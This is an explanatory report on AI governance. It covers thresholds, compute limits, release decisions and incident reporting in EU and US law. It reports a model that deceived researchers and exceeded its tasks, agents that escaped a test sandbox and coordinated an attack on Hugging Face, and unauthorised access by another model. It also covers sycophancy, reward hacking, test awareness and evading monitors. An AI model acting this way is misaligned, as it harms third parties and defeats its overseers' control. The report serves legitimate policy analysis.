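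Developers also judge their own safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with the outsiders' results on biological weapons and marked the goal as completed in October. The comparison is better evidence than a bare assurance, but Anthropic also designed it.

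### What EU and American law take over

The AI Act takes part of the decision about thresholds away from developers. It defines a class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and requires their developers to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify how much help with a pathogen a model may give.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, adds detail to the Act's rules. Signing is voluntary, but signatories, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Each developer defines its own tiers for each risk, mostly by capability, and states in advance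 when it would consider the risk acceptable. It must usually also let independent evaluators test the model. It sends its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which can itself evaluate and restrict models.

The Code also divides responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four roles: oversight of the whole process, ownership of particular risks, support and monitoring, and assurance that the process works. People in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. At OpenAI, for example, a manager who wants to launch a model might own its cyber risk, while someone outside the product team monitors that manager's work and an auditor reports to the board. This makes it harder for one executive to approve a model without proper scrutiny. But unless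 the company hires outside auditors, everyone involved still works for the business that profits from the launch.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they set and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise them for failing to follow what they publish. The federal government prefers voluntary testing. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

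| Decision | Developers' frameworks | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threshold | Developer | Lawmakers and the Commission decide which models count; the developer defines the detailed risk tiers | State lawmakers decide which models count; the developer sets its own danger thresholds |
| Measuring the model | Developer, sometimes with outside testers | Developer, usually with independent evaluators under the Code; the AI Office can also test | Developer; federal testers may have early access |
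| Judging whether the model has crossed it | Developer's leadership | Developer first, but the AI Office can disagree | Developer first, but federal officials may form their own view |
| Deciding what follows | Developer's leadership | Developer, subject to orders from the AI Office | Developer, though the Commerce Department has used export controls to intervene |

### Counting computation

Lawmakers chose the number of arithmetic operations used in training as a simple way to decide which models deserve attention. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and until recently it gave a rough idea of how capable the model would be.

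Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as test results and the number of business users.

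The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Act mentions better algorithms as a reason to do so. This makes the threshold easier to keep up to date, but it bypasses the national parliaments' subsidiarity review, which covers only draft legislation. This reduces their control, though probably only slightly, because the review rarely changes anything.

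The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Porto hospital would use far less than that to train a model on its own patient letters.

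American rules have used a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same threshold. The laws don't all count computation in the same way.

| Law | Threshold | What it counts | Who can change the number |
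|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Pretraining, fine-tuning and other steps that improve the model before deployment, including generating synthetic training data | Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | 10^26, with computing costs above $100 million | Training; also covers some cheaper models distilled from a larger one | State legislature |

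Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. New York's lawmakers later agreed to bring their law closer to California's.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer, according to a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This undermines the American figure. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses how developers might measure progress in order to control its speed. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

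Anthropic had led people to expect otherwise. In early 2025 it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but that future models would be "much bigger" (reposted in Willison, 2025). More efficient training has since made size a poorer guide to ability.

Whether the law covers these models depends on which training counts toward the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes Anthropic's clarification that its figure includes training after the main run. The figure therefore covers the main items on California's list, and most of the year's Claude models probably fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic itself may still be covered, because the law applies to any large developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold, and a reply to backslashN points out that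 "most" doesn't rule out the company's largest models being above it. But some duties, such as publishing a report before release, apply to each frontier model separately, so a developer could release a very capable model below the threshold without publishing one.

The same disclosure undermines the EU's threshold much less. A model that used 5 × 10^25 operations is at half of California's threshold but five times the EU's. The EU also counts operations used to generate synthetic data, so its total for the same model may be higher. Some models could still fall below 10^25, since many used much less than 10^26, but the Commission can bring those under the same rules individually.

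Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for the American thresholds to be lowered to 10^25 operations. This would help for a while, but better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in about fifteen months. The threshold would need frequent cuts, and each cut would bring in more developers whose models are no longer near the frontier. A computation threshold is still useful for deciding whom to inspect, as long as nobody assumes that a model below it is safe.

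### A release cancelled, a release reversed and a release filtered

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, states that in OpenAI's own tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

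OpenAI made this decision alone, on its own evidence, and nobody outside could appeal. That is worrying mainly because outsiders would have had little more influence if OpenAI had read the same results and gone ahead. A company holding back its own product is not very worrying in itself, and the cancellation cost OpenAI money and showed that its internal process can stop a launch. The case also shows a limit of capability thresholds, because the reported problem was the model's behaviour, and a model can behave badly well below a threshold for dangerous ability.

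The US government made the opposite kind of decision in June. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on 9 June, suspended them on 12 June (Willison, 2026) and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, despite the executive order's statement that there is none.

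The department could act within days and impose a decision the developer did not want, which no voluntary framework allows. But it did not have to show publicly that either model had crossed a known threshold. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Anthropic had limited ways to contest the order, because the main US statute on export controls exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A European hospital that had built a chatbot on one of the models would have had even less say in the decision.

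The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, chose to limit its model's hacking ability by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material prevented about a sixth of the increase. Test scores don't translate directly into danger, but the released model was still far better at hacking than the one before it.

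Moonshot decided how much to remove and described the effect using its own results. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Outsiders had twelve days to object before the weights were published. Afterwards they could test the model more thoroughly, but Moonshot could no longer withdraw it.

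### A shared limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits together. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of its models and called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, broadened this proposal.

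OpenAI wants evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and later ones could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes's (2026) short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh on a first proposal, but an agreement without those details wouldn't restrain anyone who wanted to ignore it.

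OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

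Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for a limit. It sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary tests, so it may warn of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. A developer can also measure it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains the model further by rewarding good results.

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's in return, but had three objections to using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. The table gives figures for four older OpenAI models, taken from 机器之心's report on Kaplan's article. The capability index is Anthropic's version of a measure that combines many tests.

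| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the rule had forbidden a loss below 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5.

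Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. They could change the final stage of pretraining, or train the model partly on a different goal, so that its loss looks worse but the finished product is just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. Making a model look weaker on a broad capability test is riskier, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or falsify the results.

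The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining might make models less safe. Developers could respond by training smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, in which any mistake in the rewards can teach a model to cheat. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, the larger ones showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI's side also has a real argument, because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models will improve as well.

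Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the figures but notes that they are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the data and on how a model divides text into pieces. A limit might also have only a modest effect. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that models with public weights and the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the best models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would follow the same pattern, since developers under a limit might put much more effort into everything it doesn't cover.

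Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees', which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. This combination is a better basis for a limit than perplexity alone, because a developer would find it harder to manipulate several measures at once. But the measures can conflict, and someone would then have to decide which mattered most.

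### The case for a higher level, and for the developer

The potential effects of a dangerous capability are a strong reason for public control. In the example based on Oates, a uniform rule worked badly because people wanted different things. Almost nobody wants their neighbours to have help with a biological weapon, so a common limit would override few local preferences and could prevent enormous harm. Portugal can't prevent that harm alone, because an attacker could use a model from a country with no limit. The EU faces the same problem on a larger scale. The subsidiarity test therefore favours an agreement that extends beyond the EU and includes at least the countries with the leading developers.

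Competition strengthens the argument. OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind. In September it paused training and testing after an AI agent escaped from a restricted environment, and it says the pause had "a real competitive cost". But a purely voluntary agreement between rivals would probably not be credible, and the November proposal includes no penalty for breaking one.

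Developers, however, know things that governments don't. Until Anthropic published its figures, outsiders had often overestimated the computation behind its models. Its charts also revealed three unreleased internal models, one of them considerably more capable than anything it sells. A regulator that examined models only at release would have missed them, even though a developer can use such models before release to speed up its own research.

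Developers can also act faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump in Anthropic's capability scores between February and April 2026, when the company released Claude Mythos Preview. A gain that previously took about six months took two. A parliament would hardly have had time to schedule a debate, but Anthropic revised its whole framework three times between the end of April and early July.

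These arguments conflict only if one party has to make all four decisions. Knowledge of a model is most useful for measuring its capabilities, and speed matters most for stopping it. Neither gives a developer a strong claim to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### Dividing the four decisions

The highest public authority that can enforce the threshold should set it. For now that means the EU within its market and national governments elsewhere, ideally using the same definitions. The authority should base the threshold on the harm it wants to prevent, for example by requiring that a model not substantially raise a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. A body such as the EU's scientific panel could then update the tests as models improve, so legislators would decide how much danger is tolerable without voting on every new test.

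Developers should do most of the measuring of dangerous capabilities, because they have the model, the equipment and the staff. Evaluators who don't depend on the developer for their income should choose some of the tests and repeat the important ones. They also need access to internal models. Kaplan supports a waiting period of a few days before a company uses a new internal model for AI research, which would give evaluators time to examine it.

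Developers have their worst conflict of interest when they judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. In the invented trial with novices, the result was compatible with both a small effect and a large one, and a company with a launch date would be tempted to believe in the small one. When a result is close to the threshold, a public authority should make the final judgement, and the developer should carry the burden of proof. The authority would need a deadline and a duty to publish its reasons, with security-sensitive details left out. Otherwise it could delay a model indefinitely or favour a domestic company undetected.

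Once a model has crossed the threshold, any level should be free to stop it, but only the public authority should be able to approve it. OpenAI would not need anyone's consent to cancel another GPT-6.1 Astra, and the Porto hospital could refuse to use a model that Brussels had approved. The authority would set the minimum result that safeguards must achieve, and the developer would choose how to achieve it. If an authority ordered a withdrawal, as the Commerce Department did in June, the developer should be able to challenge the order in court quickly.

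The main objection is that public authorities may not be good enough at judging dangerous capabilities. The AI Office has limited staff, and officials may understand a new model less well than the people who built it. A cautious authority could also keep a useful medical model from patients for months, and the people harmed by the delay would be hard to identify. These are reasons to send only borderline and high-risk models to the authority, and to pay its experts well. They don't justify leaving the judgement with the developer, who knows more about the model but has a financial interest in the answer.

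### Once the weights are public

This division of work assumes that someone can still enforce the limit after release. OpenAI can change or withdraw its model, the hospital can switch off its chatbot, and the AI Office can order a restriction. But these remedies work only if OpenAI or the hospital controls the copy that people use.

Publishing the weights removes that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model without telling its developer, train it to stop refusing requests, and perhaps teach it some of what the developer filtered out. A hospital can set limits on its own copy but not on a criminal's. National authorities can fine companies and order websites to remove the files, but they can't find every copy on private computers. The EU can apply the AI Act to the developer, and the Act gives no general exemption to open models with systemic risk. But even a successful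 order to Moonshot would not delete the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people already have.

Open weights help the lower levels set content defaults. A hospital can run an open model inside its own network, study it and adjust its answers without asking the developer, and researchers can test it without permission. No government can cut the hospital off by pressuring a foreign supplier. These benefits are large enough that a general ban on open models would fail the test of taking over no more than necessary.

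For the most dangerous capabilities, though, all four decisions have to come before publication, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. A developer should be able to publish a model that is clearly below the threshold without asking anyone. If the model is near the threshold, the developer should first offer it only through its own service, where it can still withdraw the model, and give independent evaluators time to try to restore any capabilities it removed. Moonshot's twelve days may have been enough for a few quick tests, but probably not for a serious attempt to retrain the model for cyberattacks.

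## Who acts when an AI system causes harm

A model can stay below every capability threshold and still harm people. Suppose an ordinary update makes the Porto hospital's chatbot tell some patients to take twice the right dose. Somebody has to notice the problem, contain it, report it, warn others, investigate the cause and correct it. The patient, the hospital, the developer and the authorities each have part of the information and some of the means to act, so each step has to be assigned separately.

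### Six steps

| Step | Who has the information | Who has the means |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Patients and nurses see single cases; the developer may see a pattern | Patients can complain; the hospital and the developer can check samples of answers |
| Containing | The hospital knows which patients are at risk | The hospital can switch off its chatbot; the developer can restore the old model for everyone; an authority can order a withdrawal or recall |
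| Reporting | The hospital knows about the harm, and the developer about the update | Either can report |
| Warning others | The developer knows its customers; authorities may hear from several companies | The developer can message every customer; authorities can alert one another |
| Investigating | The hospital has the patient's record; the developer has the model | The developer can reproduce the fault; an authority can demand documents and tests |
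| Correcting | The developer knows what it changed; the hospital knows whether the correction works for its patients | The developer can repair the model; the hospital can change its instructions; an authority can order either to act |

A fault can be hard to notice because it can be rare at each hospital but common overall. In an invented example, 100 hospitals each have 2,000 chatbot conversations a day, and the fault harms one patient in every 10,000 conversations. Each hospital can expect one case every five days, which looks like bad luck. If the cases are independent, the chance that a given hospital sees two or more on the first day is less than 2%. Together the hospitals can expect 20 cases a day, so anyone who could see all the cases would suspect the model within hours.

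act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's concern that the early signs of an incident are scattered and easily overwritten before the developer hears about it. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice therefore agree to track these signs continuously. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), they also have to watch news reports, research and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. Without these measures, a developer that stores no patient conversations, as in Vanderbilt's case, might never learn of the fault.

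The hospital can contain the problem in minutes and the developer perhaps in hours, but authorities are slower. Under the AI Act's ordinary procedure, a national authority that finds a system in breach gives the company up to 15 working days to correct it. If the company doesn't, the authority restricts the system in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. The Commission must settle any dispute within six months of the country's notice of the restriction. These periods protect companies against hasty bans, but they are far too long for stopping wrong doses. Authorities are useful in containment mainly because they can compel a company that refuses to act.

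Fast containment can also destroy evidence. The amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires the developer of a high-risk system to tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later search for causes. A developer should therefore be free to restore the old model at once, as long as it keeps a copy of the faulty one. Deployers must keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

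### Who must report, and how soon

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What triggers it | How soon | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | The developer first, then the importer or distributor and the national authority | Serious incident | Immediately | No. December 2027 for most sensitive uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
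| AI Act, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system | National authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems that it alone supervises | Serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | Once the link is clear, and within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | In practice no, for the same reason |
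| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Developers that have signed | The same as Article 55 | Serious incident involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, for signatories |
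| California's SB 53 | Developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developer of frontier models | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Similar to California | 72 hours | No. January 2027 |

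Article 73 currently applies to practically nobody. It covers only developers of high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, although it did not expressly postpone Article 73 itself. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that when those rules start, most systems already on the market will be covered only if their developers substantially modify them, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

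The delay leaves a gap in the EU's planned early warning system. According to the consultation text in Pharma Deutschland's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting*, Article 73 is meant to help authorities spot harmful patterns early and intervene in time. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission still expected the reporting duty to start in August 2026. Meanwhile, the companies that must report under the AI Act are the developers of the largest models, who are usually the furthest from the patient. The Porto hospital has no duty under the Act to report a wrong dose, though it may have duties under other laws, such as those on medical devices and personal data.

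The AI Office receives reports about models with systemic risk, and will also receive those about the high-risk systems that it alone supervises. National authorities will receive the other reports on high-risk systems. They must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, so in principle the Office will eventually learn of these incidents too.

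Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides most of the detail on model incidents. After the first report, a signatory sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* highlights the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. California's list has no similar category, so a hack that injures nobody may fall outside it even if a model carried it out alone.

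### One fault in five countries

This invented scenario is set in October 2028, when all the EU duties in the table will apply to new systems. An American developer, whose EU legal representative is in Ireland, updates a widely used model. The new version sometimes drops the word "not" when it summarises text in languages other than English.

| Hours after the update | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | A Finnish food-delivery chatbot reads "not nut-free" as "nut-free", and a customer has a severe allergic reaction |
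| 3 | The delivery company receives a complaint and switches off the chatbot |
| 5 | A Spanish emergency service's tool reads "not breathing" as "breathing" and gives the call low priority. The man dies. Staff go back to sorting calls themselves, and the service tells the developer and then the Spanish authority |
| 7 | A triage tool in Porto turns "should not receive penicillin" into the opposite, and a patient is gravely ill after an injection. The hospital suspends the tool and tells the Lisbon firm that made it, then the Portuguese authority |
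| 9 | The Lisbon firm reproduces the error and tells the model's developer |
| 11 | The developer connects the Spanish and Portuguese reports and restores the previous model everywhere |
| 13 | The developer warns all its customers. A German pharmacy chain finds that its chatbot sent a customer to hospital with bad advice. A Polish insurer finds that it refused life insurance to healthy people |

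The fault is the same in all five countries, but the reports go in different directions.

| Country | Who made the system | Where the system's developer must report under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | The model's developer | The AI Office, within 10 days |
| Portugal | The Lisbon firm | The Portuguese authority, within 15 days; if the tool is a medical device, the injury falls under medical device law instead |
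| Poland | The insurer | The Polish financial supervisor, within 15 days, if the refusals breach a duty that protects fundamental rights |
| Germany | The pharmacy chain | Nowhere, assuming that its chatbot is not high-risk |
| Finland | The delivery company | Nowhere, for the same reason |

Duties overlap most in the Spanish case. The emergency service, as the deployer, reports to the Spanish authority. The developer must send the AI Office two reports, one as the maker of the emergency tool and one as the maker of the model. The Office must then pass information about the tool to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is located, which here is Ireland. The provision doesn't require the Office to inform Spain, where the man died, so the Spanish authority knows only because the emergency service reported to it.

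The developer is the first to see a pattern, at hour 11, and only because two companies contacted it on the same day. The AI Office can see the Spanish, Portuguese and Polish cases once the reports arrive. It will learn about the German and Finnish cases only if the developer includes them in its report on the model, or if someone complains. The Finnish customer is unlikely to complain, because she has no reason to connect her allergic reaction to a death in Spain.

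The deadlines have a similar flaw. Developers have two days to report a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. The Lisbon firm knows about only one hospital, so it can't tell that its case is part of a widespread infringement. It could reasonably use the 15-day limit until the model's developer tells it otherwise.

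In this scenario late reports do little damage, because the developer acts before any authority does. If the developer had blamed the Lisbon firm's software and kept the new model running, ten days would have been far too long. An easy improvement would be to use one form and one address for all AI incident reports, and to send copies automatically to every country where someone was hurt. The Commission already has a template for incidents involving models with systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, and a separate draft for high-risk systems. Combining the two would give the AI Office a better view of incidents without giving it any new power over hospitals.

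### A flattering model and an attack by test agents

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that it praised plainly bad ideas. According to OpenAI, it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could tell from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Some of its testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results were good.

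Users pointed out the problem publicly before OpenAI acted. OpenAI then contained it within days, and no authority had to intervene. A deployer could have changed its own instructions, but only OpenAI could remove the fault for everyone. This was close to an ideal case for leaving the response to the developer, because the fault was visible, embarrassing and easy to reverse.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was a much harder case. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 20 July, in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, that the company had confirmed a cyberattack by an AI agent. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* identified the source as OpenAI agents that had got out of their test environment. Hugging Face gave the first public warning, though OpenAI may have noticed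 something earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Hugging Face | Confirmed the attack |
| 2 August | AI Office | Gained its enforcement powers over model developers |
| August | OpenAI | Presented details of the attack at Black Hat, a security conference |
| By 8 September | OpenAI | Filed a serious incident report under the AI Act |
| September | METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations | Gave an account of the incident after six days of investigation at OpenAI |
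| 14 October | European Commission | Euronews reported that the AI Office had requested information from OpenAI |

The Black Hat entry comes from Schneier's *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI’s Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the outside investigation found that roughly 700 agents communicated and coordinated to pursue goals that none could have achieved alone, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. A company that checked its agents one at a time could easily have missed this coordination.

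The public thus learned of the AI Office's questions about twelve weeks after Hugging Face's confirmation. Part of the delay arose because the Office had no power to compel answers in July. The Office may also have asked sooner than the public knew, because it sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first enforcement test of the EU's rules. The requests also covered a second incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent them after judging that the documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

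Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. That exclusion makes sense for experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory, but little sense once the agents under test have broken into another company's computers, since the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale.

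The definition of a serious incident is also vague at the lower end. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have interpreted the law defensibly in both cases, but a warning system shouldn't depend on the developer's view of what counts as serious. Near misses and escapes from test environments need their own reporting category, with a short form and no presumption of wrongdoing.

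### Contain locally, report upward, coordinate centrally

The steps suggest a simple rule that fits subsidiarity well. The lowest level that can stop the harm should stop it and report it, and a central body should coordinate the response. The hospital can stop its own chatbot faster than anyone else, so it shouldn't need permission. It can't see the other hospitals' cases, so it should report what it knows to the central body, which should collect the reports and warn everyone but leave each hospital in control of its own off switch. When the model itself is faulty, the lowest level that can stop the harm is the developer. Stopping a system also has to be safe. The Spanish emergency service could stop its tool only because its staff still knew how to sort calls.

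The rule works badly when the deployer hides the fault. A hospital that fears lawsuits may switch off its chatbot and tell nobody, which protects its own patients but leaves patients elsewhere at risk. Patients can complain directly to an authority, and EU law protects employees who report breaches of the AI Act, but both must first know that something went wrong. The developer may notice that the hospital has stopped using its model but may not learn why.

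Penalties for hiding incidents help only if someone finds out, so the law should also make reporting less frightening. American aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme since 1976, in which a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for AI could spare a hospital a fine if it reported an incident within a day. The scheme should not cover deliberate or reckless conduct, or take away the injured patient's right to compensation. Some careless hospitals would escape punishment, but other hospitals would be warned about the problem.

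A different problem arises when the developer may have caused the harm. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the developer first and then the authorities. This order is right for containment, because the developer can restore the old model, but it also gives the developer time to influence the account of what happened. Deployers should inform both on the same day. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had its own evidence and went public, which made the incident less likely to stay inside OpenAI, but a patient given the wrong dose has no such evidence or audience.

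A developer whose model is suspected of causing harm needs the most outside control during the investigation. In six days on site, the METR and Redwood researchers produced a much fuller account than the victim alone could have given. But outsiders who work at a company's invitation depend on its cooperation, and the next company might not invite anyone. The AI Office can use its powers over models without an invitation, and it can appoint independent experts to test them. After a grave incident, an authority rather than the developer should choose the investigators and decide when they have seen enough. The developer should still do much of the technical work because it understands the model best.

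Part of the rule fails when a model's weights have been released. If the model in the five-country scenario had been open, nobody could have restored the old version everywhere at hour 11. The developer could have published a corrected version and a warning, but it would not have had a list of everyone running the faulty copy, so each deployer would have had to act for itself. An official recall order would have had the same problem.

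This makes central coordination more important for an honest hospital, because a public notice may be the only warning it gets. In software security, researchers and companies already publish notices about flaws, and each organisation updates its own computers. A public register of faults in open models would serve the same purpose, and deployers could have a duty to check it. Some notices would need to leave out details that help attackers. These measures wouldn't stop someone who wants the fault or uses the model to attack others, so they can't replace checks on dangerous capabilities before publication.

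### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An incident can also spread beyond the reach of any authority that could coordinate the response. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such cases. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI". The two countries also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

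By 12 November the U.S. and Chinese governments were still developing their channel for alerts about serious incidents involving each country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. They also planned to share good practice in testing advanced models. Nothing public suggests that either side has used the channel yet.

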